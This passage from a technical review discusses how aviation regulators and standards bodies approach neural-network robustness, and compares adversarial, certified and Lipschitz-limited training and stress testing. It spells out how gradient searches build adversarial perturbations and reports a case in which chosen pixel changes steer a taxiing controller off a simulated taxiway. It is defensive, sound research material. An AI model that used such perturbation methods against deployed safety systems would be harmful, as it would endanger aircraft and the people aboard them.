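Issue 02 also covers the system in operation. EASA wants the system to check that its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution, and to tell the people who rely on it when they don't. The distribution check matters because a picture of a snow-covered runway can have permitted values in every pixel and still be unlike anything in the training set. EASA also wants the system to monitor its outputs.

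On information security, applicants should identify threats specific to machine learning, decide how to counter them and verify that the countermeasures work. These threats include tampering with the training data and feeding misleading inputs to the finished model. A deliberately misleading input can therefore be both a security threat and a test case under LM-13, which makes it less likely that a company's safety and security departments will each leave it to the other.

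### From guidance to rules

EASA is converting this material into regulation under rulemaking task RMT.0742. The terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the task into a general framework and adaptations for each field of aviation. The regulations EASA intends to amend include those on air navigation services, ground equipment and controller licensing. The work starts from Issue 02, so the objectives above are the best available indication of what the eventual rules will contain.

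EASA published the general framework as NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. It proposes detailed specifications, with means of compliance and guidance (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). A second NPA, planned for 2026, would link the framework to the existing aviation regulations for each field (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*; Halldale, *Navigating the Runway*). Without that link, an applicant for an air traffic control tool has a general description of trustworthy AI but no AI-specific rule to comply with.

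The latest public account of progress is AVweb's report from September 2026, which said that comments on the first NPA had closed in March, that EASA had yet to publish its responses, and that the second proposal was still to come. Neither proposal had become law. A 2024 survey gave the end of 2027 as the date for the rulemaking task (*Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (2024)). That leaves little time for a second consultation, a legal text and its adoption.

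EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules and facts) and Level 3, or advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. Wang and colleagues attacked a traffic agent trained by reinforcement learning, a method that Issue 02 did not cover but Issue 03 would. Robustness also matters more at Level 3, because there may be no controller to notice a bad output.

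EASA's own summary of this work includes robustness but gives no numbers for it. In a paper for the aviation authorities of Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) listed "robustness testing" among the evidence for AI assurance. It suggested that authorities ask applicants how they verified a model's "generalisation and robustness properties", and whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. EASA also argued that the effort should match the risk. An AI tool may need no qualification of its own if people fully and independently verify its output, but it should be qualified if an organisation relies on it without such a check.

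The word "independently" is important for a tool like SMART, where people review each suggestion, because reviewers who use the same faulty weather data as the model may approve the same mistake. EASA adds that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

The AI Act is binding law, but its robustness requirement doesn't apply directly to most aviation systems. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Developers can achieve this resilience partly through backups. A separate paragraph on cybersecurity lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must counter where appropriate. The article doesn't specify error rates or perturbation sizes.

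Article 108 applies these requirements to aviation indirectly, through a duty on the European Commission rather than on the company that builds the tool. It amended the EU's basic aviation law, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, so that the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules on AI safety components. The phrase "take into account" gives the Commission some freedom to adapt the wording to aviation. This duty is the reason for NPA 2025-07, which EASA describes as a response to the section of the Act that contains Article 15.

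In July 2026 the EU extended this duty through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which added the same paragraph to seven more articles of the aviation law. According to the commentary in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the legislators regarded this as a technical correction, and aviation keeps its existing authorities and approval procedures.

According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Omnibus also postponed the Act's high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices. The developer of a conflict detection tool will get its specific obligations from aviation rules that EASA has yet to finish, so neither date is a deadline for that developer.

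### The draft industry standard

Regulators normally leave the engineering detail to an industry standard. A joint committee of SAE International, an American body, and EUROCAE, a European one, has been writing a standard for machine learning since 2019. The standard, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, covers aircraft and ground systems. The committee described its seventh draft at an FAA meeting in August 2025 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025).

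The first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples before entering service and don't change afterwards. An applicant may use it only for functions up to DAL C in the air, or AL 3 or SWAL 2 on the ground. The ACAS Xu networks, the most thoroughly analyzed in aviation, could fall outside these limits. If engineers judge that a wrong avoidance turn would be hazardous, the function needs DAL B, and an applicant can't use the standard to get it approved.

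Speech recognition and trajectory prediction are better candidates, since a controller often sees the output before it affects an aircraft. However, the wav2vec 2.0 network in the MLEAP tests learned first from speech without transcripts and then from labelled recordings. The committee's summary mentions only "supervised mode", so it is unclear how an authority would treat the training without transcripts.

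The first issue of the standard does not cover information security, which a separate subgroup is working on. This matters little for slightly falsified inputs, because a guarantee against sensor errors of the same size covers them too. But the standard would not help against larger falsifications or tampering with the training data.

The committee calls its method performance-based because it considers safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". That is questionable if performance means an average over a test set. Two networks can both be right in 99.9% of tests while one fails in rare storms and the other fails on inputs that differ by a few feet from common encounters. The approach works only if the performance requirements set separate thresholds for behaviour under perturbation.

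ED-324 is behind schedule. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited public comments from August until mid-September, and the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The committee's reports on information security and human factors have the same target date. Its worked use cases have moved from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027, along with a study of what reinforcement learning would require. A company that follows the standard as soon as it is published may therefore have to interpret the objectives for some months without official examples.

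### The United States and international standards

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. The FAA favours introducing AI gradually, starting where the risk is low. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods and has no counterpart to LM-12 or LM-13, so it gives no figure for judging the robustness of a tool such as SMART. The FAA also intends to use industry consensus standards, so the delay to ARP6983 affects American applicants too.

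Outside aviation, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, sorts the ways of assessing robustness into three kinds. Statistical methods measure performance on test data, formal methods prove a property, and empirical methods rely on trials and expert judgement. Part 2, a standard from 2023, explains how to use formal methods. The user specifies a region of inputs and a property, such as the answer staying the same throughout the region, and then applies a suitable proof technique.

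These documents help an applicant describe evidence in terms that others recognise. EASA follows the work of the committee responsible for them, but the documents are voluntary and not specific to aviation. Users choose the region themselves, so a company could apply Part 2 correctly to a region too small to contain ordinary sensor errors.

### What applicants still have to settle

Suppose two companies seek approval for networks like those of ACAS Xu. One tests stability with position errors of up to 50 feet and accepts a changed advisory in 1% of cases. The other allows errors of 304 feet and accepts no changed advisory that the lookup table scores as much worse. Both can record the metric, perturbation and acceptable level that LM-02 calls for. Under Issue 02, the authority could object to the first company only on the ground that 50 feet doesn't represent the sensor errors in the ODD,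 and would have no basis for preferring a 0.1% limit on changed advisories to a 1% limit.

Regulators have good reason not to write a single perturbation size into a rule. No single $\varepsilon$ suits even the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, and a value chosen for surveillance data would not apply to a camera. Authorities do already set target failure rates according to the severity of the failure, but nobody has agreed how to convert such a target into a permitted share of unstable outputs. The conversion depends on how often each perturbation occurs, how long it lasts and whether a person or another system catches the error.

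The choice of method is just as open. An applicant could address LM-12 with a few thousand noisy test inputs or with a proof covering every permitted change around them, which would provide far more evidence. Neither Issue 02 nor ISO/IEC 24029 specifies when testing is enough. Britain's Military Aviation Authority concluded in its notice on AI, *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025), that it could not yet prescribe how to resolve the problems of verifying AI without "architectural mitigation", which means designing the rest of the system to limit the harm a wrong output can do.

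## Which training methods reduce sensitivity, and at what cost?

After choosing a perturbation set, a developer can train the network to be less sensitive to the changes in it. Adding noise to the training data takes little extra computation and helps with ordinary disturbances. Training on the worst changes that a search can find makes the network much more resistant to attack, but does not prove that it is robust. Two other methods make such proofs practical. One trains on a bound that covers every permitted change, and the other limits how much each layer can amplify a difference between inputs. Both have so far produced less accurate networks.

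Researchers mostly compare these methods on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, including aeroplanes and birds. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels and therefore 3,072 input values. The usual perturbation set lets every value change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, or by up to 2/255 in an easier version. There are three scores:

- Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly.
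- Accuracy under attack is the share that it still classifies correctly after a search for a harmful change. The standard search, AutoAttack, combines four attacks.
- Proved accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a proof rules out every harmful change in the set.

A search for harmful changes can miss one, and a proof can fail even when the network is robust. The share of images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change therefore lies between its proved accuracy and its accuracy under attack.

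### Noisy and transformed training data

The simplest method alters each training example at random and keeps the correct answer. If $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and biases, $\ell$ for the error on one example and $\delta$ for the random change, training looks for

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, here over the examples and over the noise. For a linear score with squared error and independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the average over the noise works out exactly:

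$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[(w\cdot(x+\delta)-y)^2\big] = (w\cdot x-y)^2+\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert_2^2 .$$

Training with noise penalizes large weights, which makes the score change more slowly on average but does not address the worst-case change. In the earlier example of a score with 1,000 inputs, random changes almost never alter the answer, so training on them produces almost no errors to correct, yet a deliberately chosen change about half as large flips the answer. In experiments by Goodfellow and his colleagues, training on noise hardly helped digit networks resist attack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all image classifiers without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy.

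Random examples work much better when the perturbation set has only one or two parameters. If haze depends on visibility alone, a few dozen visibilities between 3 and 50 kilometres leave only small gaps. But when each of 3,072 values can change separately, no training set comes close to covering the possible combinations. The nearest aviation evidence comes from the MLEAP speech tests, where further training on French radio traffic also reduced errors on unfamiliar recordings. The training data were real recordings, not altered copies, so the result supports collecting more varied data but provides little evidence about adding artificial noise.

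Training with noise can lead to a guarantee if the system also adds noise in operation. *Randomized smoothing* runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. If the true share of noisy copies that give the winning answer is at least $p$, the vote stays the same for any input change with a Euclidean size below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) used 10,000 copies per image, $\sigma = 0.5$ and a 0.1% risk that the guarantee is wrong. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the standard calculation gives $p = 0.9993$, so the guarantee covers changes up to a size of about 1.6. A change of that size, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, alters each colour value by about one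 brightness level.

A landing camera taking 30 images a second would need 300,000 network runs a second for this. A 0.1% risk of a wrong guarantee for each image would allow up to one wrong guarantee every 33 seconds on average. A developer can lower the risk only by using more copies or accepting a smaller radius.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the average over random changes with the worst change in the set:

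$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big].$$

Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so the training program searches for it. One training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of examples, typically 128 images.
2. Calculate how the error on each image depends on each of its input values.
3. Move every value a short way, perhaps a quarter of $\varepsilon$, in the direction that raises the error.
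4. Bring back any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often ten times in all.
6. Adjust the weights to reduce the error on the altered images, using the original labels.

Under LM-13, EASA suggests finding inputs on which the network fails and retraining on them. Adversarial training does the same thing more often. It finds new failures for every batch, because an input change that caused an error earlier in training may no longer cause one.

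Each round of the search takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, as much computation as an ordinary weight update. Training with ten rounds therefore takes about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training. Measuring the result also takes a lot of computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ran its attacks on only a quarter of the CIFAR test images because each adversarial example took dozens of passes.

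Searching with one large step reduces the computation needed for training, but the method can fail completely. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with the one-step gradient attack. At 2/255 the method worked, with 74.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. At 8/255 the network had 84.9% ordinary accuracy but 0.00% under AutoAttack, because it had adapted only to the one-step search. Modified one-step methods reached between 35.8% and 42.4% under AutoAttack. The best of them scored nearly nine points higher, 51.3%, against a 50-step gradient attack, so its measured robustness depended partly on the attack used.

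Longer searches lead to a milder form of overfitting. In an example from *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), accuracy under attack on the test images peaked just after the training program first reduced the size of its weight changes, then fell significantly with further training. A developer can use the version of the network saved at the peak, but has to identify the peak with data not used in the final test.

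*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard with ordinary ones. The 98 models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, published between 2018 and 2024, averaged 87.5% ordinary accuracy and 53.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. The most robust model scored 93.6% and 75.3%, so the attack overturned about a fifth of its correct answers, whereas an ordinary network would have lost nearly all of them. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, 30 models averaged 73.1% ordinary accuracy and 46.7% under attack at 4/255.

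The loss in ordinary accuracy depends on which models are compared. The most robust CIFAR-10 model scored 5.9 percentage points below the best ordinary one, which reached 99.5%. The 96 robust models that could be matched with ordinary networks of similar design scored 7.6 points lower than their matches on average. Bunzel had to approximate many of these matches, but the 41 models with an exact match scored 7.9 points lower, so the approximation probably doesn't explain the gap.

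For an ACAS Xu network, the search would be far easier. If the function is linear across a box, the worst change lies at one of the box's 32 corners, and a program can check them all. The box may contain several linear pieces, so checking the corners is a very good way to search for the worst change but doesn't guarantee finding it.

### Certified training

A search for harmful changes to an example may miss the worst one, so the error it finds can be lower than the true maximum. Certified training instead uses an upper bound on the error across every change in the allowed set. If this bound is low enough, the network is provably robust on that example.

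The simplest way to obtain such a bound is *interval bound propagation* (IBP). Each layer receives a lowest and a highest value for each input, instead of a single number, and computes the range of its outputs. The neuron from the first section has inputs 3 and 2, weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 0.2. If each input can change by 0.5, the sum ranges from −1.05 to 0.45 and the ReLU output from 0 to 0.45. Training adjusts the weights so that, at the last layer, the lowest possible score for the correct answer is higher than the highest possible score for each rival.

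The intervals are often too wide because they ignore how neurons' outputs depend on each other. If two neurons both output $x$, and $x$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors grow over many layers, and at the start of training the ranges may be too wide for the network to learn anything. Developers therefore begin with an $\varepsilon$ of zero and raise it gradually.

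Tighter bounds would seem the natural improvement. Yet De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that the loosest bounds have trained the best networks, because the error they produce changes more smoothly as the weights change. The successors of IBP mostly keep the intervals and use them more sparingly:

- CROWN-IBP calculates the final scores with tighter linear bounds, while the layers in between still use intervals.
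- SABR first searches for a harmful change, then calculates intervals for a small box around it instead of the whole perturbation set.
- MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average, $\alpha$ times the interval error plus $1-\alpha$ times the error that a search finds.

De Palma's experiments with MTL-IBP set $\alpha$, the weight on the IBP loss, to 0.5 for input changes of up to 8/255 but only 0.004 for changes of up to 2/255, so a small weight was enough for the smaller changes. SABR computes its training error on a small box that doesn't cover the full set of allowed input changes, so that error can't prove robustness by itself, and a separate verification program has to check the trained network.

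De Palma added a teacher. An adversarially trained network of the same design processes each image, and the new network learns to produce similar values in its last hidden layer while it also trains on interval bounds. Over six repetitions at 2/255, this raised average ordinary accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and proved accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. The comparison between one of these networks and its teacher shows what certified training buys:

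| CIFAR-10 network | $\varepsilon$ | Ordinary | Under AutoAttack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (teacher) | 2/255 | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| Certified training | 2/255 | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| Adversarial training (teacher) | 8/255 | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| Certified training | 8/255 | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

The proved figures cover the first 500 test images, and the other figures cover the full test set. The certified network lost 6.7 points of ordinary accuracy and, at 2/255, resisted fewer attacks than the teacher, but its resistance could be proved. For about 72% of the images, AutoAttack found no harmful change to the teacher's input, but the proof program could not rule one out within its limit of ten minutes per image. An approval authority would have to accept the teacher's robustness on those images without proof.

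At 8/255, even the certified network is right and provably stable on only about a third of the images, and this has improved little since 2021. An interval-trained network from that year had a proved accuracy of 35.0%. De Palma's had 35.5% on the full test set, although its ordinary accuracy was six points higher. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned four methods with equal budgets and also found little progress at 8/255. The newer methods were clearly better at small $\varepsilon$, but at 8/255 the original IBP was still among the best choices for higher ordinary accuracy.

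Kaulen and colleagues also found that published scores were too high. Researchers in this field commonly use the test images to choose their training settings, as De Palma did. When Kaulen and colleagues used separate validation images instead, every method gave worse combinations of ordinary and proved accuracy. EASA's guidance calls for independent test data, so an applicant couldn't claim scores from a network whose settings were chosen on the test images.

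De Palma's CIFAR-10 networks took about four and a half hours to train on one graphics processor, plus 37 minutes for the teacher, while proofs for the whole test set at 2/255 would have taken an estimated 30 hours. Kaulen and colleagues mention manoeuvre advisories for uncrewed aircraft as a reason to want such networks, but their scores and De Palma's are for standard image sets. An ACAS Xu network would be much smaller, and its five inputs would make the proofs far easier.

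### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

The last method guarantees a limit on sensitivity through the design of the layers. A network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much its output can change relative to a change in its input, is at most the product of its layers' constants. A network therefore cannot increase the distance between two inputs if none of its layers can.

A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$, and the most it can stretch a Euclidean distance is the largest singular value of $W$. Dividing all the weights by that value makes the limit 1. This is crude, because the resulting matrix may preserve lengths in one direction but shrink the others to almost nothing, and after several such layers the differences between classes disappear too. Most recent designs therefore use *orthogonal* matrices, which satisfy $W^\top W = I$ and, like rotations,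 preserve every distance. A ReLU between layers never stretches a distance, but it shrinks many by setting negative values to zero, so designers may replace it with a function such as the absolute value.

The guarantee then costs almost nothing. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the safe Euclidean radius of a classifier as

$$\frac{s_1(x)-s_2(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two highest scores and $L$ is the constant for the scores taken together. The $\sqrt2$ allows for the worst case, in which one score falls while the other rises by the same amount. With an $L$ of 1 and a lead of 0.5, the radius is 0.35. Both scores are available as soon as the network has produced its answer, so a single run gives the answer and its guarantee. Interval-trained networks may need minutes of proof per image, and smoothing needs thousands of runs. Among these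 methods, this is the most practical one for a system that has to report a safe radius for every camera image during an approach.

A small Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee a useful radius, because the radius also depends on how far the top class's score leads the next. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) reports results for Lipschitz-limited networks trained on CIFAR-10 with settings that favoured either accuracy or robustness. The network trained for accuracy reached 85% ordinary accuracy but 0% proved accuracy, while the one trained for robustness reached 71% and 47%. The two also differed in design, so the settings may not account for the whole difference. The first result still shows that a network can have a known constant and give guarantees too small to use.

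Orthogonal layers used to be slow to train, because keeping a matrix orthogonal while its weights change takes a lot of calculation. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library, reports a slowdown of about 10% on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates the matrices in a way that keeps them nearly orthogonal, and corrects the small errors after each pass through the training data. Its networks have one to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier ones had at most 32 million. It improved proved accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over previous Lipschitz networks at a Euclidean $\varepsilon$ of 1, which is the size of the change when one colour value in one pixel goes from fully dark to fully bright.

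These methods work best for Euclidean distances, but they also achieve the highest proved accuracy De Palma lists for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the maximum norm. SortNet, a specialised network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, has a proved accuracy of 40.4% there and an ordinary accuracy of 54.8%. At 2/255, its proved accuracy is 56.9% and its ordinary accuracy is 67.7%, both well behind the certified ReLU networks. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limitation at 8/255.

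Like the others in this family, this guarantee does not ensure that the network's answer is right. Brau and colleagues point out that if a network is confidently wrong, a certificate only guarantees that it stays wrong for nearby inputs.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

All these methods lower accuracy on unaltered inputs, and researchers disagree about whether this is unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues (2019) made the theoretical argument for a trade-off using an artificial task in which the label is +1 or −1. One input agrees with the label 95% of the time, and no permitted change can reverse it. Another 1,000 inputs each equal 0.1 times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of these is almost useless alone, but their average has the correct sign 99.9% of the time. If an attacker can shift each input by 0.2, the average moves from about 0.1 times the label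 to about −0.1 times the label, and its sign is wrong 99.9% of the time. A robust classifier must therefore ignore the weak inputs and accept 95% accuracy. More data can't remove this trade-off, because it comes from the task itself.

The opposing argument is that a classifier that is both accurate and robust must be possible on real tasks, because people still recognise a photograph after a change of 8/255. If inputs with different correct answers are always more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, a rule that gives each input the answer of the nearest class makes no errors and is robust at every one of these inputs. The two concentric spheres described earlier satisfy this condition for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.15. On this view, networks lose accuracy because of too few examples, poor labels or a weak training method.

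There is some evidence for the second view. De Palma's teacher, which acts as a richer kind of label, improved both ordinary and proved accuracy. Artificially generated images have improved SortNet. Kaulen and colleagues raised the ordinary accuracy of CROWN-IBP at 2/255 by nearly six points over the best published results just by choosing better settings, so poor tuning caused part of the apparent trade-off. But nobody has removed the trade-off on these benchmarks. Among Bunzel's 41 exact matches for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the smallest loss was 2.2 points.

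Both arguments are correct about the tasks they describe, but we can't tell from the benchmark results how much of the loss would remain with unlimited data. Certified training also has a drawback that neither argument covers, because it favours networks that a particular bound can handle. A gap might therefore remain between De Palma's certified networks and their teachers even with better data.

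### Training an advisory that has to switch

The optimistic argument fails for collision advisories because neighbouring advisories have no gap between them. Suppose again that the correct advisory changes from "clear of conflict" to "weak left" at 20,000 feet, and that a developer uses adversarial training with range changes of up to 304 feet. The search can move an encounter from 20,100 feet to 19,900 feet, but its training label remains "clear of conflict". It can also move an encounter from 19,900 feet to 20,100 feet, and that label remains "weak left". To satisfy the training requirements, the network would have to give both advisories at the same range, which is impossible.

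Training resolves the conflict in whichever way reduces the average error. If the data contain far more "clear of conflict" examples, the average error may be lowest when the network starts advising the turn at about 19,700 feet, because no permitted input change could then make it get those examples wrong. At a closing speed of 700 feet per second, the turn would come about 0.4 seconds late. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the value in the 900 robustness queries described earlier, the delay could be 8.6 seconds. A robustness score that counts only changed answers might improve despite the delay.

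Limiting the Lipschitz constant does not cause this problem. Brau and colleagues explain that the chosen class can still jump when the limit restricts how fast the scores change. In principle, a score could equal the distance to the switching point, positive on one side and negative on the other, so that its slope is exactly 1 and the advisory still switches at 20,000 feet. The problem arises when any training method requires the same advisory on both sides of the switch.

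The earlier test of how much worse an advisory scores can replace that demand. For a real movement of the intruder, the developer looks up the new advisory in the table. For a sensor error, training penalises the extra cost of the advisory:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x \max_{e\in E}\Big[C_{a(x+e)}(x)-\min_k C_k(x)\Big].$$

Here $E$ is the set of sensor errors, $a(x+e)$ is the advisory that the network gives for the measured encounter, and $C_k(x)$ is the table's cost of advisory $k$ for the true encounter. The penalty is almost zero near the switch but can be large for a turn in the wrong direction. Because the advisory changes abruptly, training needs a smooth substitute for this expression, such as one that weights each advisory's cost by how strongly the network's output favors it.

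Plain noise training can also help a network account for sensor error. If a developer adds realistic sensor errors to the inputs, keeps the table's costs for the true encounter as the targets, and trains with squared error, the ideal network outputs the average cost over all the true encounters that could have produced the measurement. Choosing the advisory with the lowest average cost is then the best decision that the measurement permits. However, EASA's MLEAP project aimed for a network that fits the ACAS Xu table completely. A network trained with noise departs from the table by design wherever the costs bend sharply, so the developer would need to test it against the averaged costs.

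### From one perturbation set to another

A guarantee for one set of perturbations also holds for any set inside it. For CIFAR-10, a Euclidean ball of radius 0.5 contains every change of up to 2.3/255 per value, so a proof for that ball also covers those changes. A proof for 8/255 per value covers Euclidean distances only up to 0.03, because a larger change could fall entirely on one value and exceed the limit.

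Realistic disturbances often lie outside both. In the earlier haze example, with a runway three kilometres away, a limit of 8/255 covers haze only when visibility exceeds about 110 kilometres. Moving the image sideways by one pixel can change the values along the edge of a white marking by half the brightness range. A network trained at 8/255 may cope with haze or movement better than an ordinary one, but its scores are not evidence that it will. Kaulen and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to perturbations outside the maximum norm.

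Training on noise gives little protection against deliberate changes, as the digit networks showed. Even two attacks within the same limits can give opposite results, as with the one-step method at 8/255. A developer therefore needs to train on the perturbation set that the system will face. Interval bounds make this straightforward for the ACAS Xu networks, because the training program can give each input its own limits, taken from the sensor errors calculated earlier.

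## What can testing show about robustness?

Testing can find failures or estimate how often they occur, but a test designed for one purpose is usually poor at the other. Testers find failures by choosing inputs they expect to cause trouble, whereas estimating a failure rate requires inputs that occur as often in the tests as in service.

### Searching for a counterexample

A counterexample is an input inside the perturbation set for which the model's output is unacceptable. Testers can search for one using gradients, as in adversarial training, by taking small steps that reduce the margin while staying inside the set. If the margin drops below zero, the search has found a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the model on it once.

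A search that finds no wrong advisory does not prove that none exists. In the earlier example of a bump between two grid points, a search that starts at 0.3 and may move by up to 0.2 has a wrong advisory within reach. It stops at 0.3, however, because the slope there is zero and gives it no direction to follow. Restarting from a random point between 0.1 and 0.5 works about a quarter of the time, because only the last quarter of that range has a slope. If each of five inputs had to start in the right quarter of its range, about one random start in 1,000 would succeed.

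How much a failed search shows about robustness therefore depends on the search method. The network that adapted to one-step attacks during training looked robust until a stronger search found input changes that made all its correct answers wrong. Developers who report a failed search should at least state the perturbation set, the number of steps and the number of restarts.

### Adaptive stress testing

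A wrong advisory doesn't necessarily lead to a collision, because the next one may correct it. Adaptive stress testing therefore searches whole simulated encounters. At each time step, a program chooses a disturbance $x_t$, such as a pilot's turn, and it looks for the most probable sequence that ends in failure:

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\;\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_T\in E.$$

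Here $s_t$ is the state of the encounter and $E$ is the set of failures. Probability matters because almost any system fails if another aircraft behaves strangely enough.

The program uses reinforcement learning. Its reward for each disturbance is the logarithm of that disturbance's probability, so adding up these rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. It also receives a bonus if the run ends in a failure, or a penalty equal to the smallest distance between the aircraft if the run ends safely. Because the penalty is smaller when the aircraft come closer together, it guides the search even before the program has found a failure.

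In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS Xa. This member of the ACAS X family replaces the current system on airliners and advises climbs and descents. They counted a near mid-air collision as a failure, meaning that two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the search controlled the simulator through the seeds of its random number generators because the simulator was too complicated to control everything explicitly.

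The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 simulations per encounter. Plain random simulation found none in the same computing time. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilot took to respond, so a climb that had been sensible brought them together. The search also found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters with three aircraft. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and the same climb rate, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it.

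The search chose disturbances to cause failures, so the 18% is not a failure rate. MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated nearly six million encounters using a later prototype and found that the probability of a near collision was about 1 in 5,700 per encounter. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that when a search finds no near collision, one may still have been possible.

Another version of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for encounters where only one fails. Of 2,700 starting encounters, 10 led to cases where only ACAS Xa failed, and 22 led to cases where only the older system failed. After retraining a network, a developer could use the same comparison to look for failures that the previous version didn't have.

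These experiments provide little evidence about sensor errors, because the simulated sensors had no noise and the search varied only how the pilots flew. The prototypes were also not neural networks.

### A taxiing network that fails between the dashes

In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) applied adaptive stress testing to a neural network that steered a simulated Cessna 208B along a taxiway, and disturbed its input images directly. The network used one 8 × 16 pixel greyscale image each second. In 400 runs with undisturbed images, under four cloud conditions, the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds.

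Searching over all 128 pixels at every step would have been impractical, so a proof tool called Marabou calculated which pixel changes, up to a limit $\delta$, would push the rudder furthest in each direction. The search then had to choose only the direction and size of each push. A run failed if the aircraft strayed more than 10 metres from the centreline.

When limited to full pushes left or right, the search found no failure at a $\delta$ of 0.027 but found one at 0.028, about seven of the 255 brightness levels. At 0.04, pushing steadily to the left was enough to cause a failure. At 0.035, a steady push was not enough, but the search found a sequence that took the aircraft off the taxiway by steering it right and then sharply left. When the researchers replaced Marabou's changes with the most harmful of 5,000 random ones for each image, the aircraft stayed within five metres at 0.035,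 so random testing would have missed the failure.

The failing runs crossed the centreline in the gaps between its painted dashes. Julian and colleagues replayed the disturbances from other starting points, and only the runs that crossed in a gap reached the edge of the taxiway. This gives the developer a specific weakness to correct.

The method's estimate of which failures are likely is less convincing. It assigns a probability to the size of each disturbance but not to its pattern, so it gives the worst possible pattern the same probability as random speckle of the same size. It also assumes that disturbances are independent from one second to the next, but some, such as dirt on a lens, persist.

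### Neuron coverage

Testers want to know when they have searched enough. One proposed measure is *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons that at least one test switches on. The stricter version mentioned earlier also requires each neuron to be off in at least one test.

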